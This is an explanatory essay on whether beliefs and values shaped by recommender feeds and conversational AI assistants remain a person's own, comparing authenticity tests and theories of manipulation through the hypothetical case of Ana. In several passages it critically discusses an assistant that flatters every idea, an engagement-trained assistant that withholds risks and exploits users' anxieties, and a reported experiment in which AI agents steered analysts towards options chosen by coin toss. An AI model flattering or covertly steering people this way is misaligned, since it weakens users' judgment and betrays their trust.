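# AI systems that shape beliefs and values at scale: autonomy, authenticity and the duty of transparency

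## Autonomy, authenticity and the two kinds of AI system

Two kinds of AI system now shape what large numbers of people believe and want. Recommender systems select and order the videos, posts, songs and products that a platform shows each person. Conversational AI systems, or assistants, answer questions, give advice and argue in ordinary language. Philosophers have long asked what makes a belief or value a person's own, and these systems have made that a practical question for engineers and lawmakers. If software helped change someone's mind, are her new beliefs and values still her own, and what should the company behind the software have told her?

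In a hypothetical case, Ana has a permanent post in a town payroll office and for years has valued security above most other things in a job. Over three months she comes to think security matters less than she used to believe, and by the end she is ready to give notice and work for herself.

Suppose a video feed brought this about. Ana paused over a clip of a woman who had left an office to restore furniture, the feed showed her more clips like it, and by the third month she spent most evenings watching people who had quit their jobs. Nobody at the company that ran the feed chose the theme. Or suppose an assistant argued for leaving, using only true information about what self-employed bookkeepers in her region earn, how long her savings would last, and how often employers like hers had cut staff. Or suppose the assistant offered no arguments but praised every thought she had. It told her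 that grumbling about a colleague showed high standards and that daydreaming about leaving showed courage. It would have praised a decision to stay just as warmly, but Ana mostly wrote to it on bad days.

In every version Ana ends up with the same opinion and the same resignation letter in her drafts folder, so the versions must differ in how she got there. Even feeble praise may matter. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 US adults faced invented personal dilemmas. They grew more confident in their choice when a chatbot agreed with them, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed.

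### Autonomy and its two dimensions

Autonomy is a person's effective capacity to govern their own life. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Carina Prunkl, 2023) divides it into two dimensions, authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs, values, motivations and reasons be in some relevant sense their own, and not the product of manipulative or distorting outside influences. Agency is the ability to act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options.

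AI can damage authenticity or agency without affecting the other. For authenticity, one of Prunkl's examples is adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust what they want to fit what is available. A recommender that preselects the options can cause this, and Ana's feed, which hardly ever shows a contented payroll clerk, is a plausible instance. For agency, Prunkl gives the example of a racially biased automated decision system that keeps patients from getting health care without changing their values.

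Prunkl drew the distinction because policy documents use the word "autonomy" for both concerns. Some guidelines call for protection from manipulation and deception, while others call for humans to keep the power to decide. The remedies have little in common. Rules against fraudulent manipulation of voters, for example, do not give the passenger of a driverless car authority over it. Ana's case mainly tests authenticity, since her agency looks intact in all three versions, where she can resign or stay as she pleases. If she came to hand every decision to the assistant, however, she might lose the competence to decide, which Prunkl counts as a harm to agency.

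Authenticity is much harder to pin down, because everybody's values come from somewhere. In *Recommended Selves*, Étienne Brown (2026) imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but deep down wants to paint. She realizes this only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. The colleague's question changes what she wants and brings her closer to desires she endorses. Likewise, if Ana's love of security was really her anxious father's, the feed may have weakened an attachment that was never her own, and the change may not have been a loss. The fact that an outside influence changed her is therefore not enough to show a wrong. An influence undermines authenticity only if it leaves a person with beliefs, values or desires that fail some stated test of being her own. Philosophers disagree about the test. Some ask whether she would endorse the desire on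 reflection, while others look at how she acquired it.

A recent experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a reason for caution about settling the matter by asking the person. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advisory programme run by a fictional farming cooperative. They made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the researchers did not tell the analysts this. The agent was instructed to argue persuasively without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence pointed to the other option.

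The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If they had ignored it, the coin toss would have produced agreement about half the time. Among analysts who already had a view before consulting the agent, 60% changed it when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. Most analysts (77%) used the agent's arguments in at least one written answer, but only 15% said outright that they had borrowed them. Afterwards, 52% regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the analysts who acknowledged following it.

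Those 52% were not necessarily wrong. A person who accepts a good argument normally comes to own the conclusion, and we don't think less of a student's belief in evolution because a teacher supplied the reasons. But it is uncomfortable that if the coin had landed the other way, many of the same analysts would presumably have defended the opposite method with the same sense of ownership. The experiment is a limited guide to Ana's case. Anthropic's researchers strengthened the agents' leanings on purpose, and they warn that the effect may be weaker in everyday work. A choice between two statistical methods is also much shallower than a value someone has lived by for years. The agent had less influence on the closing question of whether to expand the programme. When it recommended expansion, 54% of analysts backed it, and when it advised against expansion, 36% still did. By then, the researchers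 explain, the analysts had their own results and a set threshold to compare them with, but Ana has no such threshold for how much security a life needs.

### Manipulation, coercion and rational persuasion

Much of the worry about authenticity concerns manipulation, which is usually defined by contrast with rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion influences people by offering reasons, evidence or arguments for them to assess. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that encourages a user to exercise by explaining the benefits for the heart. On the account they adopt, coercion gets someone to act by using physical force or a severe threat to leave them no acceptable alternative. Manipulation falls between the two, as influence that seems wrongful but neither forces people nor gives them honest reasons.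 Gabriel and colleagues imagine a fitness assistant, trained to maximise engagement, that withholds the risks of excessive exercise and plays on users' worries about their bodies.

There is no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a man who has failed to persuade a woman by argument and will not use force. He might charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her, or lead her to doubt her own judgment. People call all of these manipulation, but it is difficult to find a definition that covers them. If manipulation is hidden influence, nagging doesn't count, since a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. If it is any influence that works by non-rational means, then dressing smartly for a job interview counts, which seems absurd. Defining it as either trickery or pressure covers the list better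 but doesn't explain why the same word should apply to both.

Software complicates the question of intent. An algorithm might try many kinds of notification and keep those that increase use of an app. It could easily settle on one that we would call manipulative if a designer had chosen it deliberately, even though no one did. Some philosophers would conclude that manipulation does not require intent, and others that this is not manipulation. A position in between faults the designers for failing to take care. Ana's feed is a case of this kind.

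The dispute also affects what researchers measure. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 233 participants on financial and emotional decisions. It describes the danger as the exploitation of biases and emotional weaknesses to steer people towards harmful outcomes. That is sensible to test, but that definition would leave out a system that used the same tricks to get people to save more or drink less, and many philosophers think manipulation for someone's own good is still objectionable to some degree.

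The arguing assistant may still have wronged Ana, even though it persuaded her with true facts, for two reasons. First, a selection of true facts can mislead. If the assistant knew how many new sole traders give up within a few years and left that out, it gave Ana a lopsided picture. Second, Gabriel and colleagues point out that some choices change the person who makes them. Nobody can fully know what a different career will be like before trying it, and the career may alter what the person values. They take up an argument by the philosopher Akhlaghi that pressing someone about such a choice, even with good reasons, can fail to respect her right to learn for herself who she will become. If this argument held at full strength, much ordinary friendly advice would be wrong, which counts against it. The argument is stronger when the advice is unsolicited, and Gabriel and colleagues think that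 whether the user asked is one of the conditions that might matter for an assistant.

### How each kind of system is made

A recommender system decides which items from a large stock a user sees, and in what order. Brown lists Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Amazon, Spotify, Netflix and Tinder among the apps that depend on one, and together these have billions of users. On a social media platform, the system typically works in stages. It first removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. From what remains, possibly millions of items, it picks around 500 that might interest the user. It scores each one, mainly on how likely the user is to engage with it, and then adjusts the order, for instance so that one creator does not fill the screen.

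The scores are based on engagement signals, which are records of behaviour such as likes, comments, shares and viewing time. In effect the system estimates how people similar to Ana responded to posts similar to this one, and her own past behaviour counts for more than her age, her location or the people she follows. A ranking formula then combines the predictions, usually with deductions for things like clickbait. The system contains no opinion about secure jobs. It recorded that Ana paused over the furniture clip, which doesn't show whether she was glad to have watched it, and that people with similar histories watched similar clips.

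An assistant, by contrast, is built around a large language model, a program that developers first train on huge amounts of text, most of it from the internet, to predict the next word. For example, the model should learn that "door" is more likely than "chair" to follow "Someone opened the". This stage, called pre-training, needs no human labels. It produces a model that can continue almost any text, whether a rant or a recipe, but has no particular disposition to help anyone.

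Developers therefore train it further. They may show it examples of good conversations. They also collect people's ratings of its answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores how good a conversation is. They then adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers also write rules of good conduct, often called a constitution, and have a model judge whether the assistant's answers comply.

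An assistant gets most of its manner, including its readiness to argue or to agree, from the ratings and the rules, and ratings can reward flattery if raters like it. An assistant also differs from a feed in that it writes new sentences for Ana and can answer the objection she raised a minute ago, while a feed can only choose among things that already exist.

Ana does not know that the feed counted her pause, what the raters were looking for, or which rules the developer wrote. This raises two questions for everyone who uses such systems. Which of these influences, if any, undermine authenticity? And what must the people who build and run the systems disclose about the existence, aims and workings of the influence? The answers partly depend on each other. If manipulation is wrong because it is hidden, a notice that Ana read and understood would largely remedy the wrong. If it is wrong because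 it pressures her, or praises her ideas whether or not they are good, she could know all about it and still be less able to make up her own mind.

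## Tests of whether a belief or value is still one's own

Philosophers have offered several tests that could settle whether Ana's wish to resign is really hers. The tests depend on different things: what she now thinks of the wish, how it formed, whether she could know what explains it, and whether she could still give it up.

### Endorsement on reflection

The oldest of the tests comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to keep scrolling. On Frankfurt's view, as Niker, Felsen and colleagues describe it in *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, a decision is autonomous if the desire behind it fits the person's higher-order attitude, however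 she came by that attitude. A smoker who lights up while wishing she didn't want the cigarette therefore fails the test, while one who is content to want it passes.

Ana passes the test in all three versions of her story, because she is glad to care less about security and wants to be the sort of person who would resign. In the feed version, she may also wish that she didn't want to spend her evenings watching clips. If so, her desire to watch is not her own in Frankfurt's sense, although her desire to resign is. But her desire to resign passes whether the assistant flattered her or argued from true facts, and distinguishing those two cases was a large part of why we wanted a test.

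### Acceptance of how the attitude formed

John Christman's account adds the history of the desire. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, lists the four conditions that Christman set in 1993 for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire while she was aware of it, or would not have resisted had she been aware.
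2. Her lack of resistance did not come from factors that limit self-reflection.
3. Her self-reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.
4. She is minimally rational about the desire now, with no manifest conflict of desires that significantly affects what she does.

The arguing assistant does well here, because Ana could follow how her mind changed from one argument to the next and didn't object. The flattering assistant does badly. If she had learned in the first week that it would praise a decision to stay just as warmly, she would probably have stopped consulting it about her job. Constant praise may well have limited her self-reflection too, since it never gave her occasion to defend a thought.

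The feed is harder to judge. If Ana had known that pausing for a few seconds would fill her feed with furniture restorers for three months, she might not have minded, because most people know roughly how feeds work. She might also have been appalled that something so trivial was shaping her view of her career. The result of the test depends on how she would have reacted, and neither she nor the company can be sure of that.

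### Absence of a covert explanation

Colburn thinks Christman's account is nearly right but doesn't explain why a desire's history matters, or why it is important that the person would not have resisted how the desire formed. He proposes that a preference is inauthentic if it has a covert explanation, one necessarily hidden from the person who has the preference. For an explanation to be covert, some set of true facts, together with general laws such as those of psychology, must produce the preference. The person must not believe all of those facts, and it must be impossible for them to explain her preference while she believes them all.

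The last part makes the test less strict than it sounds, because a desire doesn't fail just because the person doesn't know where it came from. Colburn imagines waking up with a desire to climb Ben Nevis and no idea of its source. Perhaps he saw a photograph of the mountain a few days earlier. If someone reminded him of the photograph, he could still want to climb, so the explanation doesn't need to stay hidden.

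He contrasts this with the story of a New Jersey cinema that flashed advertisements for ice cream too briefly for the audience to notice. The researcher behind the story later admitted faking the evidence, but the story still works as a thought experiment. Suppose a member of the audience wants ice cream and then learns about the advertisements. Her desire may vanish, or it may survive as a craving that she now disowns. It may also survive because she finds other good reasons for eating ice cream, in which case the images were probably not the real explanation. None of these outcomes leaves her content to want ice cream while believing that the images are why she wants it.

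According to Colburn, the problem is that the person's own explanation of her preference no longer matches the one a well-informed observer would give. Normally the two agree. If someone says he wants to learn the piano because piano music is valuable, an observer will say he wants to learn because he believes piano music is valuable. But the fox in the fable says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, while an observer would say he doesn't want them because he couldn't reach them. Colburn holds that people's perspectives have some authority over what makes their lives go well, and that people lose this authority when the real explanation of a preference is hidden from them.

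Ana's case with the flattering assistant resembles the cinema example. Once she learns that it would have praised any plan, she can hardly keep treating its praise as a reason to leave, and she may no longer want to. If she instead finds that she was bored and underpaid all along, the praise was not the real explanation and the wish is her own. With the arguing assistant, Ana and an observer would both explain her wish by citing the earnings figures and the staff cuts.

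For the feed, the answer depends on how much the explanation includes. Ana knows that she watched many clips about people who had left their jobs, but she may not know why there were so many, or how few of the people who regretted leaving appeared. Colburn's definition doesn't settle how remote a fact can be and still belong to the explanation. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment raise the same difficulty. An analyst who learned of the coin toss could still keep her choice because the arguments for it were respectable.

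### Responsiveness to evidence

A value can pass all of these tests and still seem too hard for the person to revise. Niker and colleagues discuss a case that Blöser and others devised in 2010. Pat is a 70-year-old grandfather who believes that children flourish only if their parents are married. Nobody indoctrinated him, he formed the belief authentically half a century ago, and it fits everything else he values. Yet he cannot bring himself to reconsider it, even though his son's children are flourishing in a stable home with parents who never married.

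Niker and colleagues conclude that autonomy involves being able to examine a value critically in two ways: in the light of one's other values, and in the light of new experience and evidence, including what other people say. They call the second ability evidence-responsiveness, and Pat has only the first. To sketch how this might work in the brain, they borrow a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches the threshold for one option. Pat starts so close to the threshold for rejecting his son's choice that hardly anything could bring him to the threshold for accepting it. They acknowledge that the sketch is preliminary, but it suggests how a person can take in new information and still be very unlikely to change his mind.

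Ana might have failed this test before any software influenced her. If nothing could have persuaded her to weigh security against other goods, the clips may have loosened a value that was as fixed as Pat's. The test applies equally to her new opinion. Suppose that in April she reads that many new bookkeepers in her region fail within two years. If she would give this proper weight, she passes, whichever system influenced her. The feed makes her less likely to do so, because it seldom shows her such evidence.

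The flattering assistant threatens Ana's responsiveness in a different way. Niker and colleagues use "pre-authorization" to describe how people give certain sources easier access to their decisions, usually because those sources share their outlook or know more than they do. In experiments with short invented scenarios, people judged an influence significantly less undue when its source shared their worldview, even after the researchers controlled for familiarity. These judgments concerned whether the influence was welcome, not whether it was proper. Pre-authorization saves time when the source deserves trust, but it also makes people check less carefully. Niker and colleagues suggest in passing that people now pre-authorize algorithms too. An assistant that has agreed with Ana a hundred times could easily seem to share her outlook and so gain her trust, whether or not it had been right.

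### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Feed | Arguing assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective endorsement | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Acceptance of how the attitude formed | Unclear: would she have resisted had she known? | Passes, if it left out nothing important | Fails |
| No covert explanation | Unclear: would the wish survive knowing how the feed chose the clips? | Passes | Fails, unless she has other reasons that explain the wish |
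| Responsiveness to evidence | Doubtful: little contrary evidence reaches her | Passes, if she would still weigh contrary evidence | Doubtful: misplaced trust weakens her scrutiny |

Treating the result of these tests as a pass or a fail is a simplification. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, stresses that autonomy comes in degrees, so Ana's wish could be partly her own in both versions of the case, but more so in one.

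Only Frankfurt's test depends solely on what is in Ana's mind when the question is asked. Christman's and Colburn's tests give the same results for all three versions, but they can differ in other cases. Suppose Ana hates being argued with and would have closed her laptop if she had seen where the conversation was heading, but she can now recite every argument and still finds them good. She fails Christman's first condition but passes Colburn's test. Suppose instead that a cinema-goer doesn't mind subliminal advertising and would not have resisted it, but would lose her desire for ice cream if she learned what caused it. She may satisfy Christman's conditions, but she fails Colburn's test. Nothing improper ever happened to Pat, so he can pass every test except the test of evidence.

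Colburn accepts that foolish and even malicious preferences can be authentic. The requirement that values respond to evidence is more demanding, since it concerns how a person's values relate to the world as well as how she acquired them. It is also easier to abuse, because someone who thinks Ana is making a mistake may say that she is ignoring the evidence when she has simply weighed it differently.

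### Objections to the tests

An influence strong enough to change what Ana wants may also change what she wants to want. After three months of clips she may admire people who take risks and feel slightly ashamed of the clerk she used to be. She endorses her wish to resign, but the feed produced both the wish and the endorsement. Niker and colleagues make the same point about indoctrination, which can shape the higher-order attitudes that Frankfurt's test relies on. Reflective endorsement is therefore not a complete account of what makes a desire one's own.

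The usual repair is to require that the endorsement itself have an acceptable history, as Christman's second condition does. But that condition needs an independent account of what limits self-reflection. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a value could claim that the people who hold it can't have been thinking clearly. Colburn's test avoids that dispute, but a proud convert can pass it. A woman might say, accurately, that a sect kept her from her family for a month and repeated its doctrine until she believed it, and be grateful that it did. She knows the whole explanation and still believes the doctrine. If something is still wrong, it is probably that no evidence could now change her mind, which the fourth test addresses. None of the tests seems sufficient alone.

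A second objection is that everyone's values come partly from other people. If an outside source were enough to make a value inauthentic, almost nobody would have values of their own. Colburn adds that such a rule would misclassify preferences. If a friend lends you a CD hoping to get you hooked on Handel, and it works, the rule would count your new taste as inauthentic, though it is no less yours. An addiction that a person acquired without anyone's help would count as authentic. So would the fox's contempt for the grapes, which is a standard example of an inauthentic preference. Niker and colleagues go further, arguing that people need the influence of others to develop the capacity for independent judgment.

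Some moral philosophers still think that a change of heart deserves extra suspicion if another person caused it. Their opponents reply that the examples used to support this view often involve outcomes that would be bad whatever their cause, such as a talented student giving up college to please her boyfriend. They suggest evaluating the change itself, regardless of whether it came from the person or from someone else.

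That reply is right that an outside origin is not a fault in itself, but it doesn't follow that only the outcome matters. Sensible people disagree about how much security a life needs, so an outsider who judged Ana's change only by its content would be replacing her view of a good life with his own. Colburn worries that we would then call preferences authentic only because we already thought they were right. All four tests allow for outside influence, and for three of them it is not enough that the person ends up content.

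The last objection concerns changes that a person welcomes afterwards but would have rejected beforehand. A man who grew up despising a group of people may come to have friends among them, though he would have resisted the change had he foreseen it. Taken literally, Christman's first condition counts against the man's new attitude. But if we go by his later judgment instead, any influence thorough enough to make people grateful for it would pass the test, and the objection about manufactured endorsement returns.

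One answer is to judge the process separately from its result. In January Ana might have been horrified at the thought of resigning but still agreed that she should listen if someone showed her that her job was less safe than she thought. She probably would not have agreed to settle the question by asking a machine that praised whatever she said. Christman's condition can be read this way because it concerns how the desire developed. The man in the example may also have been willing in principle to learn from the people he met.

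Someone can be glad of a change in himself and still have reason to worry about how it came about. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, imagine someone who has struggled all his life against a bad habit and wakes up one day to find it gone. He would be happy, but he might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. They argue that a well-meaning manipulator who gets people to eat better and work harder harms them in this way by making them opaque to themselves, though they allow that the benefit may sometimes outweigh the harm.

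Enoch separates two values that are usually both called autonomy. Non-alienation means that a person's life accords with her deep commitments, and sovereignty means that she has the final word. If Enoch breaks his diet, he is sovereign but acts against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away over his protests, his life accords better with his commitments, but he loses the final word. If an employer enrols its staff in a good pension scheme and lets them opt out by ticking a box, they get the savings they care about and can still refuse, so both values seem intact. Enoch thinks the proper connection between the two is still missing, because the savings match what the staff care about only through somebody's knowledge that people seldom change a default. He sees a similar structure in some theories of knowledge, which require a belief to be true because of the believer's competence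 and not by luck.

This helps with the possibility that the feed helped Ana by easing an anxiety she had taken over from her father. Her new life may suit her better, and she will sign the letter herself. But if her judgment played no part in the improvement, her autonomy still falls short of the ideal. This is a smaller complaint than saying the feed gave her an alien value, and it leaves open whether anyone wronged her.

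### Whether a system can manipulate without intending to

Manipulation is one way of undermining authenticity. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence, in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if she is not conscious of it and could not easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. Because the definition requires intention, it raises a separate problem for software, which may have no intentions.

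A psychiatrist's advertisement on a health website is ordinary advertising. If a platform shows it only to people it suspects of being depressed, at the hours when it expects them to feel worst, Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation. Such tactics can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, and for reasons that are not authentically their own. The second harm is close to Colburn's covert explanation. Susser and colleagues' account also explains why people feel played when they discover the tactic, which they seldom do after hearing an argument or receiving an open threat.

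However, some manipulation is done openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is too dangerous, tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terribly guilty and cancels, though she may know what he is doing. In another of Klenk's cases, an employee drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, openly hoping that she will relapse and lose a promotion to him. Klenk also describes a woman approaching thirty who works in online marketing. She knows why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products, but they still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

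Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt to do it covertly. They argue that once a person knows someone is trying to influence her, she can take that into account like any other fact. This is plausible for a salesman's flattery, which loses much of its force when the customer notices it, but less so for Janice, whose guilt doesn't depend on her overlooking anything. Other philosophers say that manipulation requires only that the manipulator hide his intention, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that teenagers who press a friend to smoke make their intention obvious.

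Klenk has a further argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be hidden, whether a salesman has manipulated a customer depends on whether she sees through him, even by a lucky guess, although he has done exactly the same thing either way. The definition also suggests that victims should have been more alert, and it encourages governments to educate the public when they might do better to regulate the manipulators. Susser and colleagues could answer part of this argument by counting attempts as manipulation, whether or not the target notices. They describe attempted covertness as central, but they also hold that, strictly speaking, a manipulator succeeds only if his target is unaware.

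Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if he uses a method to try to get another person to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals the reasons she may have for it. Janice's father may sincerely believe that she has good reason to stay at home, but he chose guilt because it would work, and he would have chosen it even if it had shown her no reason at all. If he had mentioned her mother's fear once, because he thought Janice had overlooked it, he would not have been manipulating her.

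Klenk admits that his definition counts parents with small children and most sellers as manipulators, and that it may include coercion as a special case. He accepts this because he treats "manipulation" as a morally neutral term, so whether a particular instance is wrong remains a further question. His position is consistent, but a law against manipulation in his sense would prohibit much of ordinary commerce, and lawmakers would need a second test to find the cases worth prohibiting. The hidden-influence account is narrower and closer to what most people mean when they accuse someone of manipulation, although it does not cover Janice's case.

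It is easier to attribute carelessness to a machine than deceit. Even for people, conscious intention may be too strict a requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Some philosophers still require intent for manipulation proper, and call software's influence "manipulation-like" or manipulation in a looser sense. Klenk's approach lets us ask more directly why a designer or a system uses one method of influence rather than another. For example, a meditation app's notifications are manipulative if the designers send them simply because they keep people using the app, and would have sent them whether or not they reminded users of a reason to meditate.

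In 2021, Klenk also suspected that machines might be unable to influence people in any other way, since most could not grasp cause and effect, let alone what makes something a reason. That argument is less persuasive now that assistants routinely give reasons and answer objections. Whether they understand reasons is still open to dispute, but designers can select a method because it reveals reasons, even if the machine using it understands nothing.

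The flattering assistant is careless in Klenk's sense if its developers rewarded whatever answers people liked without asking whether those answers helped anyone to judge. The feed is harder to classify because Klenk's definition still requires an aim. The company aimed to keep Ana watching and didn't care whether the clips gave her any reason to watch, so it may have manipulated her into spending her evenings watching. But nobody aimed to make her resign, so the intention that the hidden-influence account also requires is missing. Her change of values was a by-product, and it may fail the tests of authenticity even though nobody manipulated her into it.

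The arguing assistant can produce the opposite combination. Two assistants might give Ana the same true and relevant facts in the same words. The first company trained its assistant to help people see their reasons, while the second trained its assistant to say whatever changes minds, and good arguments happened to work best on Ana. On Klenk's account, only the second company acted manipulatively. But he distinguishes manipulative action from manipulated behaviour, and his definition covers only the action. Ana received the same reasons from both assistants, so her wish to resign is equally her own either way.

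## How recommender systems change what people want and believe

Ana's feed never argued with her, and nobody at the company behind it wanted her to resign. Whether it could have changed her values anyway depends on how a feed selects the next clip and how watching the selected clips affects people. Platforms keep most of their code secret, but the general design is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They think the same basic structure is standard on all major news and social media platforms for which such information exists.

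### The four stages of a feed

The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for a later stage to rank lower. A platform typically moderates once for all its users, then runs the remaining stages separately for each person. The furniture restoration clip that caught Ana's eye breaks no rule, so it stays in the pool.

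Candidate generation comes next. The pool may contain millions of items, or sometimes billions according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), and scoring them all carefully would take too long. On feeds built around following, the candidates are mostly new posts from accounts the user follows. On other feeds, a small, fast model roughly predicts what the full ranking model would choose. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes a similar step within ranking, where a light model scores thousands of candidates so that a heavier one has fewer to score. An item that drops out early never gets a careful score. If a bookkeeper posts that she regrets going self-employed, and the fast model predicts that people like Ana will scroll past, the post is dropped however good it is.

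In the ranking stage, the system scores each remaining candidate. Models trained on past engagement estimate how likely the user is to like, share or comment on the item, and how long she will look at it. A formula that some platforms call the value model multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. The predictive models are trained only for accuracy, so the judgment about what matters lies in the weights. YouTube gives priority to watch time, and Facebook uses different weights for different people. Google and LinkedIn have used an algorithm to choose the weights that most improve a single overall measure, such as retention (whether users keep coming back). Engineers also revise the weights when the app changes. For example, a bigger "like" button attracts more likes, so each like is a weaker sign of interest.

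Re-ranking then adjusts the order of the list as a whole, because otherwise ten posts about the same scandal could fill the screen. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from one author, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many similar videos can appear close together. A penalty on repeated authors would have spared Ana a run of clips from the same furniture restorer, but not ten clips by different people about ten different resignations. A strict cap on similar videos might have prevented those.

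### Scoring two posts

Brown quotes a simplified value model from Thorburn and colleagues:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Here "Pr" means the estimated probability. The first four terms reward engagement, and the last three lower the score of items that look untrustworthy. The weights are illustrative. The formula gives no unit for viewing time, so we assume minutes.

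Suppose two candidate posts remain for Ana's feed one evening. In one, a bookkeeper gives her income and working hours for her first two years of self-employment. The other is a clip of a man throwing his office pass into a river while a voice warns that your employer would replace you within a week. If someone asked Ana which she would rather see, she would choose the bookkeeper's post. The table shows invented estimates and what each adds to the score.

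| Term | Bookkeeper's post | Office pass clip |
|---|---|---|
| Like (× 1) | 0.10 gives +0.10 | 0.05 gives +0.05 |
| Comment (× 3) | 0.02 gives +0.06 | 0.05 gives +0.15 |
| Share (× 10) | 0.02 gives +0.20 | 0.04 gives +0.40 |
| Viewing time (× 4) | 0.3 gives +1.20 | 0.7 gives +2.80 |
| Fake account (× −6) | 0.01 gives −0.06 | 0.05 gives −0.30 |
| Low-quality news (× −7) | 0 gives 0 | 0 gives 0 |
| Clickbait (× −10) | 0.02 gives −0.20 | 0.10 gives −1.00 |
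| Total | 1.30 | 2.10 |

The clip ranks first because of its predicted viewing time, although Ana is only half as likely to like it and it loses a full point as possible clickbait. Without the viewing-time term, the bookkeeper's post would score 0.10 and the clip −0.70. With it, the clip stays first unless its estimated probability of being clickbait rises above 18%. The predictions may all be accurate, since Ana probably would watch the man and his office pass for 42 seconds, but the formula has no term for what she would have asked for.

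### Why engagement signals miss second-order desires

Brown argues that this is a general fault of recommenders that depend on engagement signals. He imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at another for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed the second video, or it may only have caught his eye, though he thinks such videos are a waste of time. He may have watched because he hated it, or not watched at all because his spouse had started talking to him. The platform records the same twelve seconds in each case. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point in the 1970s about inferring people's preferences from their choices. In Brown's illustration, someone who sees a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feels ashamed of having bought another packet.

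Frankfurt's test depends on second-order desires. If behaviour doesn't reveal these desires, a feed built on behaviour will often work against them. Brown concludes that current recommenders work against them by design, which is somewhat too strong because some signals are more deliberate than others. When someone clicks "See Fewer Posts Like This" on Instagram, for example, the value model can count the click as a negative. But such clicks are rare, and viewing time accumulates whether or not the viewer intends it as a signal.

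There is good evidence that people want to use these apps less than they do. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomised experiment that gave some participants temporary incentives to cut their social media use. According to a later policy brief by Allcott and colleagues, the study took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults and focused on six platforms. The effects persisted after the incentives ended, which suggests that social media are habit-forming. The researchers also let people set limits on their own future screen time that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to do this, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Their screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

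A person who sets such a limit in the morning expects to want something in the evening that she would prefer not to want, so the limits are rare behavioural evidence of second-order desires. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 22 minutes were measured directly. Neither figure isolates the effect of ranking, since people may find an app hard to put down because their friends are on it or because the phone is always within reach. Most of the screen time remained after people set limits, so presumably they were content with a good deal of it.

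*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw all these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

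Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking had selected, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets varied, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.) But they valued political tweets from the engagement ranking less than those from the chronological timeline, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. Brown's complaint therefore holds up for political tweets, because the ranking kept people on the platform but gave them political tweets that they valued less. The complaint doesn't hold up for tweets in general, at least when the ranking is compared with a chronological timeline.

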